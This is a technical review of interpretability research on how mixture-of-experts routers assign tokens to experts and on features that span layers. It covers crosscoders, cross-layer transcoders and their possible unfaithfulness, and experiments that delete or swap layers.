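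The top-eight result is less impressive than it sounds, because OLMoE activates only eight experts in each layer, so any selected expert that raises the target's logit at all will be in the top eight. The control result is also close to what the architecture produces by itself, since the router leaves out an average expert 87.5% of the time. The informative results are that the router consistently selected the labelled experts on matching sentences and that these experts often ranked first. The test measures only the direct path from the expert to the logits, and the researchers did not remove an expert to see what changed.

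Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts are "fine-grained task experts", with jobs such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than domain specialists or token processors. As further evidence, they pointed out that in late layers, experts differ from the layer average much more when the vocabulary is sorted into 5,000 clusters than into ten. But their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, can never rise when clusters merge, so finer clusters are likely to give higher scores for almost any kind of specialisation. For example, if an expert promotes only words about bees and the layer's average is half bees and half wasps, the score is 0.31 with separate clusters for bees and wasps, and 0 with one cluster for insects. The game expert in the table, which is arguably a specialist in a small domain, has the same pattern as the LaTeX expert.

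### Unrelated features in one expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) asked what makes the router choose an expert, regardless of how large that expert's output is. They compared two hypotheses. Under *domain specialisation*, the features that lead the router to choose an expert belong to one coherent area, as features for anatomy, diseases and medical procedures do. Under *superposed specialisation*, they come from several largely unrelated areas.

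They described the router's input using sparse autoencoder features, whose limits as units also apply here. The router gives each expert $e$ a score $s_e(x)$ and selects the $k$ highest. If $\tau_e(x)$ is the $k$th-highest score among the other experts, then expert $e$ is selected when the margin

$$m_e(x) = s_e(x) - \tau_e(x)$$

is positive. Lasy and colleagues used the gradient of this margin to estimate how much each active feature helped the expert get selected. They favoured features that helped mainly on tokens where the expert was in fact selected, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

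For each expert, they then took the 20 most predictive features, had a language model describe them, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert's features all concerned one domain, they should fall into one cluster. If they were a random selection, and the clusters were equally large, the expected number would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

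The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. The features leading to one expert are therefore more closely related than randomly chosen features, but they still cover many subjects. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, the router selects the same expert for words about bruises and other injuries, for code and mathematical notation, for the ends of brand names, and for electronic components such as diodes.

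The exact count depends on the clustering. Medicine might easily take up three or four of the 50 clusters, so a true medical specialist would not score 1. But a single domain would be unlikely to cover 11 clusters, and the examples of bruises and diodes don't depend on where the cluster boundaries fall.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral developers' analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources such as GitHub, legal texts and scientific papers. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. An expert that specialized in one source would have a ratio far above 1 for that source and near 0 for the others. A few experts had very high ratios for sources such as GitHub, but most ratios were close to 1.

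#### Why a router might group unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues offered two explanations. One is interference, which does little harm when features seldom occur together. A token about diodes is rarely also about bruises, so one expert can use the same neurons for both subjects without mixing them up. Features for a disease and its treatment are more likely to be active at the same time, so they would interfere more if they shared neurons. But related subjects may need some of the same computations, which would be a reason to handle them in the same expert. The other explanation, which Lasy and colleagues left open, is that experts group tokens that need similar processing.

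The other explanation is load balancing. Without correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest unused, so developers often add a penalty for uneven use. If a training batch contains only a few subjects, the router can reduce the penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts. For instance, if a batch were made entirely of medical text, sending all of it to a single medical expert would incur a large penalty.

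The load-balancing explanation depends on how varied the batches are. OLMoE was trained on batches of about 4 million tokens, enough for a thousand texts of 4,000 tokens each, so a typical batch probably covered many subjects. The explanation is stronger for training setups that balance the load within much smaller parts of a batch. In 2025 Qiu and others reported that models trained this way used the same experts for texts on different topics. This supports the explanation, although it doesn't show that each expert ends up with a collection of unrelated features.

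#### Explaining the router's choices

To explain each expert in words, Lasy and colleagues took its 45 most predictive features. For each feature, they gave a language model passages where the feature was active and the router selected the expert, and others where the feature was active but the router did not select it. The model combined the results into one description of the expert. A second model used this description to predict whether the router selected the expert in new passages, which it had done in 15% of them.

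| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labelling method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

A simpler method that showed passages to the language model without sorting them by feature scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. Sorting by feature therefore helps, but many of the router's choices remain unexplained. In gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the passages selected using the descriptions were correct.

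The scores for Herbst and colleagues' method are much lower than the 0.8 in their own paper, and much of the difference comes from the test. Suppose someone using a label correctly accepts 80% of positive examples and wrongly accepts 10% of negative ones. With ten of each, the F1 is 0.84. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it falls to 0.68 because there are more negatives to accept by mistake. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer and drew positive examples from anywhere the router selected the expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues had used only the strongest outputs. The original labels may therefore still describe peak activity, but the lower scores show that people can't use them to predict reliably when an expert will be active. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

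Token identity still explains part of the routing. In the middle of OLMoE, a predictor given only the current token reached an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.74 for one given the sparse autoencoder features. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. So the older view of experts as token processors fits OLMoE much better than it fits gpt-oss-20b.

### What a linear router can and cannot separate

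Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, started from the router's arithmetic. A router is usually one matrix $P$ that turns a token's hidden state $x$ (the normalized residual stream) into a score for each expert. For any two tokens,

$$\lVert P x_i - P x_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P \rVert\, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $\lVert P \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If two hidden states are close, their scores must be close as well. The paper proves a tighter version that looks mainly at the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Close scores usually lead to the same experts. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, and the lowest selected expert leads the highest rejected one by more than $2\delta$, then both tokens get exactly the same experts.

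This offers a simple explanation of why texts from different domains often use different experts. Texts about biology and programming tend to produce different hidden states, so the router can send them to different experts without representing either subject as a category. Wang and colleagues confirmed in five models that similar texts had similar patterns of expert use.

The rule doesn't work in reverse, because tokens with similar router scores can have very different hidden states. OLMoE's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions and its router produces 64 scores, so a hidden state can move in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any score. For example, suppose there are three perpendicular features for spices, program code and weather, and two experts with router weights $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. A token about spices, $(1, 0, 0)$, and a token of code, $(0, 1, 0)$, both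 get the scores $(1, 0)$ and go to the first expert. A linear router can therefore produce the mixture of unrelated features that Lasy and colleagues observed. Wang and colleagues concluded that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their measurements include many pairs with different hidden states and similar scores.

Wang and colleagues also analysed load balancing. Suppose every hidden state has the form $\mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi_i$ differs between them. If $\mu$ raised one expert's score more than the others', it would push every token towards that expert. They proved that, under a simplified balancing penalty, the router must give $\mu$ nearly the same effect on every expert's score, so that it has little influence on the choice. In gpt-oss-20b, whose training included such a penalty, the router weakened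 the common direction in deep layers. They saw no such pattern in two models trained without the penalty.

This supports part of Lasy and colleagues' argument. In a batch of medical text, whatever the tokens all share as medical text would be part of $\mu$, and balancing would train the router to ignore it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why specialisation by topic disappeared in the models Qiu and others studied.

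#### The same question, different experts

Even within one domain, expert use can be hard to predict. Wang and colleagues took solutions by about 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. They compared two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either. For example, two sets of eight with six in common have an overlap of 6/10, or 60%.

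The experts chosen for different authors' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60%. The overlap was about the same for one author's solutions to different questions, and much higher for one author's repeated solutions to the same question. The author's way of writing apparently affects the choice of experts at least as much as the mathematical content does.

The 60% figure is hard to interpret without those comparisons. If every expert were used equally often, each set would contain 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%. All the texts were also solutions to mathematics problems, so the experiment can't rule out that some experts specialise in mathematics as a whole.

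The choice of experts also depends on depth and context. In its first layer, gpt-oss-20b routed the word "apple" to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code, but fewer experts were shared in later layers. The OpenMoE developers had instead found that context hardly matters. Wang and colleagues attribute that finding to insufficient training.

The last layers of gpt-oss-20b could use almost identical experts for unrelated prompts. They did this while the model read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but the choice of experts diverged once the model began to answer the exam question. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the model predicted prompt text nearly as well as before but was much worse at predicting answers. Someone who studied only prompts would conclude that the other 20 experts were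 dispensable. The researchers suspect that this happens because gpt-oss begins its answers with the same few tokens whatever the question. They did not see a comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, a model without that kind of reasoning output.

### Domain neurons across expert boundaries

An expert that handles several unrelated subjects might still keep them in separate neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for such neurons in six models. They measured how much neuron $i$ of expert $e$ writes to the residual stream over a set of texts $D$:

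$$I_i^e(D) = \lVert w_i^e \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(g_e(t)\, h_i^e(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $h_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $w_i^e$ is its output vector, and $g_e(t)$ is the router's weight for its expert, which is zero when the router doesn't select that expert. A neuron gets a high score if it is strongly active, its output vector is long, and the router gives its expert a large weight.

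The texts came in nine groups covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, with multiple-choice questions grouped separately from other text. Zhou and colleagues split each group in half and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. Two halves of the same group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Different groups shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random sets.

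The selected neurons were concentrated in some experts but not confined to them. When the researchers selected the top 1%, a tenth of the experts held 53–84% of a group's neurons. When they selected the top 12.5%, a tenth of the experts held 36–62%.

This concentration could account for some of the overlap. If each half's selection includes 200 of an expert's 1,000 neurons, the two selections would share about 40 by chance. Zhou and colleagues calculated this expected overlap across all experts, and the actual overlap was 22–40 percentage points higher. The two selections therefore matched on particular neurons within an expert, as well as on which experts mattered.

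#### Mixed experts with preferences

To see whether each domain had its own experts, Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons selected for only one domain (single-domain neurons). They called an expert *enriched* for a domain if the domain's share of these neurons was significantly higher in the expert than in the whole layer. For example, if mathematics had 10% of the layer's single-domain neurons but 30% of those in one expert, that expert would be enriched threefold for mathematics. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given domain, and they contained 66–83% of its single-domain neurons.

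The router also sent more of a domain's tokens to the experts enriched for it. Across experts, the typical rank correlation between enrichment and the router's preference was between 0.37 and 0.67. Part of this correlation comes from how enrichment is measured, because the router's weight is a factor in each neuron's score. When the researchers corrected for how often each expert was used, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. This is modest, but it was positive in every model, so the scoring formula doesn't explain all of the correlation.

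These results are compatible with both sides of the older dispute. An expert can contain more mathematics neurons and receive more mathematical text than most experts, while also containing neurons that matter for medicine and chat. Comparing domains would show its preference for mathematics, even though a full list of what it processes would show a mixture.

However, "domain" only loosely describes what the neurons have in common. The two halves of each group came from the same datasets, so they also shared a style and layout. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with other text on the same subject, the average overlap across several selection sizes was only about 35%, compared with 61–67% between halves with the same format. The neurons chosen for medical multiple-choice questions evidently depend on the questions' form as well as their subject.

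A neuron can also score highly without having a single meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to digits could score highly for mathematics but be equally active on dates and prices in other text. Because the score adds up magnitudes, two neurons can both look important even if their contributions cancel out.

A label for an expert may also become outdated during training. Zhou and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of OLMoE and OpenMoE and found that the ranking of neurons changed more than the ranking of experts. Between the first and last pre-training checkpoints, the rank correlation for neurons was 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE. Neurons within experts kept changing even when the share of tokens going to each expert barely changed. Most of the later training stages changed the rankings very little, except the one where the base model first learns to follow instructions.

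### Pruning neurons instead of experts

Zhou and colleagues used their scores to prune models, which means permanently removing parts to reduce the memory a model needs. A common method removes whole experts, on the assumption that some are dispensable. If the important neurons for each domain are spread over many experts, removing the least important neurons, wherever they are, should work better.

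They tried two ways of combining the scores from different domains. The summed version adds up a neuron's scores, which favours neurons that contribute a lot overall. The balanced version divides each score by the domain's total and then takes the neuron's highest value, so a neuron that matters a lot in one domain can be kept even if it does little elsewhere. Both versions rank all the neurons in a layer together, so some experts lose many more neurons than others.

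With 75% of the neurons left, both versions kept 90% to 98% of the original performance in all six models. The results are more mixed in the comparison with REAP, which removes whole experts. The table gives average scores over 11 tasks for the two models where the comparison was possible.

| Model and share kept | Original | Neurons, summed | Neurons, balanced | Whole experts (REAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
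| GLM-4.7-Flash, 75% | 74.70 | 67.86 | 71.90 | 68.99 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50% | 78.45 | 52.66 | 40.18 | 60.77 |

In the first case, removing neurons worked better only with the balanced version, while in the second, removing whole experts worked better by eight points. That margin is some evidence that expert boundaries matter functionally. However, the two methods used different data and different measures of importance, which may explain the gap instead.

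The choice of texts can matter more than the choice of unit. When Zhou and colleagues scored the neurons of Qwen3 on all eleven of their pruning domains and kept half the neurons with the summed version, the model got only 4% on MBPP, a set of Python programming problems. It got 66.8% when they scored the neurons only on the five domains that involve writing text or code. The first selection had removed neurons that the model needed for programming, even though code was among the eleven domains.

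### Peak activity, routing and contribution

Much of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish where an expert writes most strongly, which tokens the router sends it, and how much its neurons contribute over a whole body of text. Suppose an expert receives 900 ordinary connecting words and 100 terms from role-playing games. It writes a vector of length 0.2 for each connecting word and of length 5 for each game term. Its strongest outputs are all for game terms, while 90% of the tokens it receives are connecting words. The squared lengths add up to 36 for the connecting words and 2,500 for the game terms, so "game expert" is a good description of what this expert contributes.

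Now suppose the lengths are 1 for the connecting words and 2 for the games. The strongest outputs are still all about games, so the label would be the same. But the squared lengths add up to 900 for the connecting words and 400 for the games, so most of the expert's contribution comes from outputs the label doesn't describe. Herbst and colleagues' label scores can't distinguish these two experts, because the test uses only the strongest outputs.

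A vision model shows the same gap between what an expert receives and what it responds to. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, trained small image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts. The router mostly separated animals and other living things from man-made objects, and the images it sent to one expert often belonged to the same category. The researchers then bypassed the router and passed every image through every expert to find which images produced the strongest responses. In the first set of images, one expert seemed to respond most strongly to deer, but a more varied set showed that it responded most strongly to grainy textures like those in the deer photographs. Because this test includes images that an expert would never normally process, it shows what the expert could respond to, not only what it responds to in use.

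Herbst and colleagues found clean single-neuron detectors inside experts, while Lasy and colleagues found experts that serve unrelated subjects. These findings can both be true because the first is about neurons and the second is about whole experts. An expert could have one neuron for bruises and another for diodes, in which case the neurons would be good units of analysis and the expert would only be a collection of them. To conclude from clean neurons that an expert is coherent, Herbst and colleagues must also assume that the router sends it related tokens, and the results from gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE count against that assumption.

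Studies disagree about whether a short label can describe a whole expert. Herbst and colleagues consider the expert "a valid and effective unit of analysis", though they don't claim that experts are fully monosemantic and recommend treating labels as tentative. Lasy and colleagues describe experts with long lists of separate conditions, and point out that even successful interventions on experts don't settle the question. Other researchers have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code, and have switched refusals on and off by deactivating a small set of experts. These results show that those experts take part in a behaviour, but an expert that often processes Spanish may still process other text most of the time.

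Ablating labelled experts would help decide between these views. If a label describes most of what an expert contributes, removing the LaTeX expert should make the model worse at closing brackets but barely affect its predictions on a broad sample of other text. If the label describes only the expert's peak activity, removing it should also worsen predictions on the many other tokens the router sends to it.

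## Features and computations that span layers

Every expert belongs to a single layer, and researchers usually train a learned dictionary on one layer at a time, as they did for most of the dictionaries in the experiments on neurons and heads. Training this way assumes that a feature and the computation behind it fit within a layer. This assumption can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. One layer may write a feature that persists through many others, or several layers may compute a feature together.

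Suppose the MLP in layer 3 detects French text and adds the vector $(2, 0)$ to the residual stream. If no later layer writes along that direction, the vector remains there after layer 10. A researcher who trains a separate sparse autoencoder on the stream after each of layers 3 to 10 finds eight features for French, one per autoencoder, although the model computed the feature only once.

Joint computation is different. Suppose a neuron in layer 4 and a neuron in layer 5 write along the same direction, with these strengths:

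| Text | Layer 4 adds | Layer 5 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| English legal text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| English poetry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For example, layer 4 might add 1 to a total for both French and legal text, while layer 5 adds 1 for both French and poetry. Neither layer alone singles out French, but a later neuron that activates only when the total exceeds 1 responds only to French. Removing either layer lowers the total for French to 1, so the neuron stops responding.

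In this example, layer 5 makes no use of what layer 4 wrote. Let $F_4$ and $F_5$ stand for everything the two layers add to the stream $r$. After both layers, the stream is

$$r + F_4(r) + F_5\big(r + F_4(r)\big)$$

If $F_5(r + F_4(r))$ is close to $F_5(r)$, layer 5 barely depends on layer 4's output, and the two layers work almost like one wider layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, described two such layers as "almost parallel branches" and used the term *cross-layer superposition* for features spread over them. They expected this to arise naturally when a model has more layers than a computation has steps. If layer 5 does need layer 4's output, the layers perform successive steps, and treating them as one layer would hide a step.

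### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for features that span layers using a *crosscoder*. This is a sparse autoencoder that reads the residual stream at several layers and rebuilds it at each of them from a single list of features. If $r^l$ is the stream at layer $l$, then

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, r^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat r^l = W^l_{\text{dec}} f + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

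$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert r^l - \hat r^l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert W^l_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

Each feature $i$ has one activation $f_i$ but a separate output vector for every layer. The length of each vector shows how strongly the feature is present in that layer. The penalty adds up these lengths, so a feature that is equally strong in eight layers is penalized as much as eight entries in separate dictionaries. This makes the loss comparable with the total loss of separate autoencoders.

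A crosscoder can use fewer entries than separate dictionaries for each layer because it counts a feature once, even if the feature appears in several layers. In an illustration by Lindsey and colleagues, two features persist through five layers, and the model combines them into a third feature, which is present in three layers. Separate dictionaries need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 entries, while an ideal crosscoder needs three.

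An experiment on a real 18-layer model compared one crosscoder for all the layers with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. It also needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model's activity equally well. However, training it took more computation, about twice as much to reach the same loss at large compute budgets.

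Most features in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder were strongest in one layer and faded in the layers before and after, often gradually. A feature could grow gradually because several layers compute it together, or because one layer computes it and the next amplifies it. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that distinguishing the two would require further research, ideally circuit analysis.

The directions of most crosscoder features changed substantially from layer to layer, though less than chance would predict. A vector that simply stays in the stream keeps its direction, so persistence doesn't fully explain these features either. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Many features appeared in both places, often along rather different directions. MLPs apparently pass on many features while changing their direction,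 and a search for one fixed direction across layers would miss this.

Jermyn and colleagues did a similar experiment with attention in April 2025, again on an 18-layer model. They chose layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads, and trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors, which hold what each head reads from a position before the attention weights are applied. One autoencoder covered layer 4, another covered layer 10, and a third covered both. At the same reconstruction error, the shared autoencoder had about half the combined L0 of the two separate ones. At the same L0, its normalized error was about 0.3 lower.

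Jermyn and colleagues considered this significant evidence that attention representations span layers. It is weaker evidence that the layers compute something jointly, because L0 would also halve if heads in both layers separately read the same persistent features from the residual stream, as with duplicate heads within a layer.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder on the residual stream describes what the stream contains, but not how the model computes it. For circuits, Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer transcoders*, which replace a model's MLPs. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

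$$f^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, r^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}} f^{\ell'}$$

Here $r^\ell$ is the stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, and $\hat m^\ell$ approximates its output $m^\ell$. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat m^\ell - m^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\, f^\ell_i\big)$$

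where $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ joins all of a feature's output vectors into one long vector. The tanh levels off, so the penalty roughly counts active features.

Each MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds to the residual stream, so a feature that merely stays in the stream does not appear again in later outputs. A cross-layer transcoder removes the repetition that occurs when later MLPs write the feature again or strengthen it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, gave a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1.

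Shorter paths also make a circuit easier to trace. In example graphs for a prompt about capitals, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. Each method had 10 million features in total. For another prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens in the cross-layer graph, compared with 37% in the graph for the separate transcoders. The rest came from reconstruction errors.

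Shorter paths may account for part of that improvement. If features account for 80% of the influence at each step, they account for 64% over a path of two steps and 41% over a path of four. A score that gives partial credit for each explained step was nearly equal for the same two graphs, at 0.80 and 0.78.

The description is also incomplete. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They chose prompts that the model answered correctly but without high confidence, so this was a harder test than ordinary text.

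### When a dictionary skips a step

The Copenhagen example also shows that a cross-layer graph can leave out interactions between features. In the graph from separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other. None of these interactions appear in the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that, if the model really works this way, their cross-layer transcoder describes a different mechanism from the one the model uses.

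*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that training encourages such shortcuts. The researchers built a toy model whose computation they knew. It takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Their LessWrong post describes the experiments at length.

Layer 0 makes the two comparisons. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ add up to 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and to 0 if they are equal. Layer 1 adds the results of both comparisons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its neuron is active only if both pairs differ.

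With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any layer 1 features. The answer is yes for four of the 16 possible inputs. Four layer 0 features each activated on one of these inputs and wrote the answer directly to layer 1's output, so the transcoder replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. Separately trained transcoders kept the second step, and their layer 1 features used the results of the two comparisons.

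Training favors the shortcut because its penalty is lower. Suppose a feature with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Joined together, the four vectors have length 2, so with $c = 1$ the penalty is $\tanh 2 \approx 0.96$. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of $4 \tanh 1 \approx 3.05$. The crosscoder's penalty, which adds up the lengths, would be 4 in both cases.

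Researchers can tell a shortcut from real joint computation by stopping the later layer from reading the earlier layer's output, while leaving that output in the stream. In the French example, the total is still 2 because layer 5 never used layer 4's output. In the toy model, layer 1 no longer receives the comparisons, so it can't give the right answer.

Evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers. Transcoders for single layers, trained together in the same way, had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to the top prediction came from layers 0 and 1. But a transcoder that correctly merges repeated features would also move them to earlier layers, so these results don't show how many of the model's real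 steps the transcoder skipped. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two different projects.

The researchers found a more specific discrepancy in a passage of the MIT software licence, where Gemma completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The single-layer transcoders had features that promote forms of "sell" and others that promote present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. They found no counterpart to these verb features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model had simply memorized the passage.

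A commenter replied that the transcoder might just have missed a feature. The researchers agreed that it had, but argued that the training loss systematically causes such omissions. They also acknowledged that the cross-layer account could be right, since nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than 1 and −1. This is a reasonable test for predicting behaviour, but it is not enough to show whether a model performs an intermediate step, because two different algorithms can agree on every input.

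Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by intervening in the original model. The influence that the graphs assign from one feature to another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. The effects of the same interventions in the original and replacement models were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These checks support particular short-range connections much better than a whole path from input to output.

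The researchers who raised the objection propose two changes to training that might help, though they have tested neither. One is to add up the lengths of a feature's output vectors, as crosscoders do, and the other is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. A commenter who tried summed lengths for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

Training a transcoder for each layer doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. When 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature for that input. It could then use one active feature instead of three, although the layer processes that input like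 any other. Penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's essentially removed the feature. Olah did not expect an exact match between the Jacobians to be desirable in real models, where superposition would also affect the Jacobian.

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Researchers can also test layers without a dictionary, by deleting or reordering them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any one layer except the first barely affected a transformer's predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without further training. But interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia.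 In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran many of the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in reverse or random order. Benchmark scores fell gradually, and by less than when those layers were skipped. Scores fell most on tasks that required mathematics or reasoning. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did the most damage, quickly reducing performance to the level of guessing.

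A small example shows why a model can tolerate swapping two layers but not replacing one with a copy of the other. Suppose one layer adds $(1, 0)$ to the stream when the text is French, and another adds $(0, 1)$ when it contains a question. Both use only information that was in the stream before either ran, so a question in French gives $(1, 1)$ in either order. Deleting the second layer leaves $(1, 0)$. Replacing it with a copy of the first gives $(2, 0)$, which lacks the question signal and also doubles the French one.

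If a network tolerates swapping two layers, each layer can use the residual stream at the other's position, so the two must represent the information they need in a similar way. If each layer instead had its own code that only the next layer could use, changing the order would disrupt the computation. Tolerance to swapping does not show that the two layers do the same job, however. Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions.

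Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured the two properties separately, using one test that exchanges two layers and another that replaces one layer with a copy of the other. The effect of each test was measured by KL divergence, which is how far the next-token probabilities move from the original model's. In Llama 3.1 8B, exchanging changed the probabilities less than replacing did for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, and the median ratio of the exchange divergence to the replacement divergence was 0.27. In Pythia, the gap between the two tests grew during training.

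Some layers are nearly interchangeable even by the stricter test. In Llama, 27 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers had a replacement divergence below 0.05, but no pair in Qwen3-8B was below 0.10. A low divergence may mean that the two layers compute similar things, or only that neither adds much to the residual stream.

The choice of test also affects which layers look safe to remove. Garcia removed three layers from each model and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 10.2% when the layers were selected using exchange tests and by 48.1% when they were selected using replacement tests. In Llama, the increases were about equal, at 40.3% and 39.1%.

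To examine how layers depend on one another, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time, mostly on mathematical word problems, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The second-half layers were about as important as the first-half layers for predicting the next token, but they had little effect on predictions for later tokens.

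In terms of the earlier formula, layers in the second half operate nearly in parallel, so merging them should hide relatively few steps. Merging layers in the first half risks hiding more, because those layers build more on one another's output.

The order of blocks still matters in some models. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. Repeating one block in place of a series of different blocks reduced the gain in class separation in the model's representations from 2.53 to 0.84. Changing only the order of the original blocks also affected the representations and predictions.

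### Stages of processing

Layers may still have roles that depend on their depth, even if few have a job of their own. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Attention is more local, and the model depends heavily on the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probes find more information, but intermediate predictions barely improve |
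| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and predictions improve quickly |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Csordás and colleagues also found that intermediate predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network. They then trained linear maps between the layers of a small and a large Qwen model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. In Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder for three models of different sizes, early and late layers shared features across all three models, but the middle layers of the two larger models had many features that the smallest lacked. Larger models may therefore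 have new representations as well as spreading similar computations over more layers, though Lindsey and colleagues called their analysis very preliminary.

Researchers don't agree on how many stages there are or where they begin. *ShishuLM* (2025) describes the first 20% of layers as mixing information between tokens, the next 65% as compressing it, and the rest as refining the prediction. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) instead divides layers into groups for forming concepts, reasoning and producing text, and classifies some of the reasoning layers as idle. Lad and colleagues warned that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can occur at once. The stages are averages over many tokens, so we can't infer from them what a particular layer does for a particular word.

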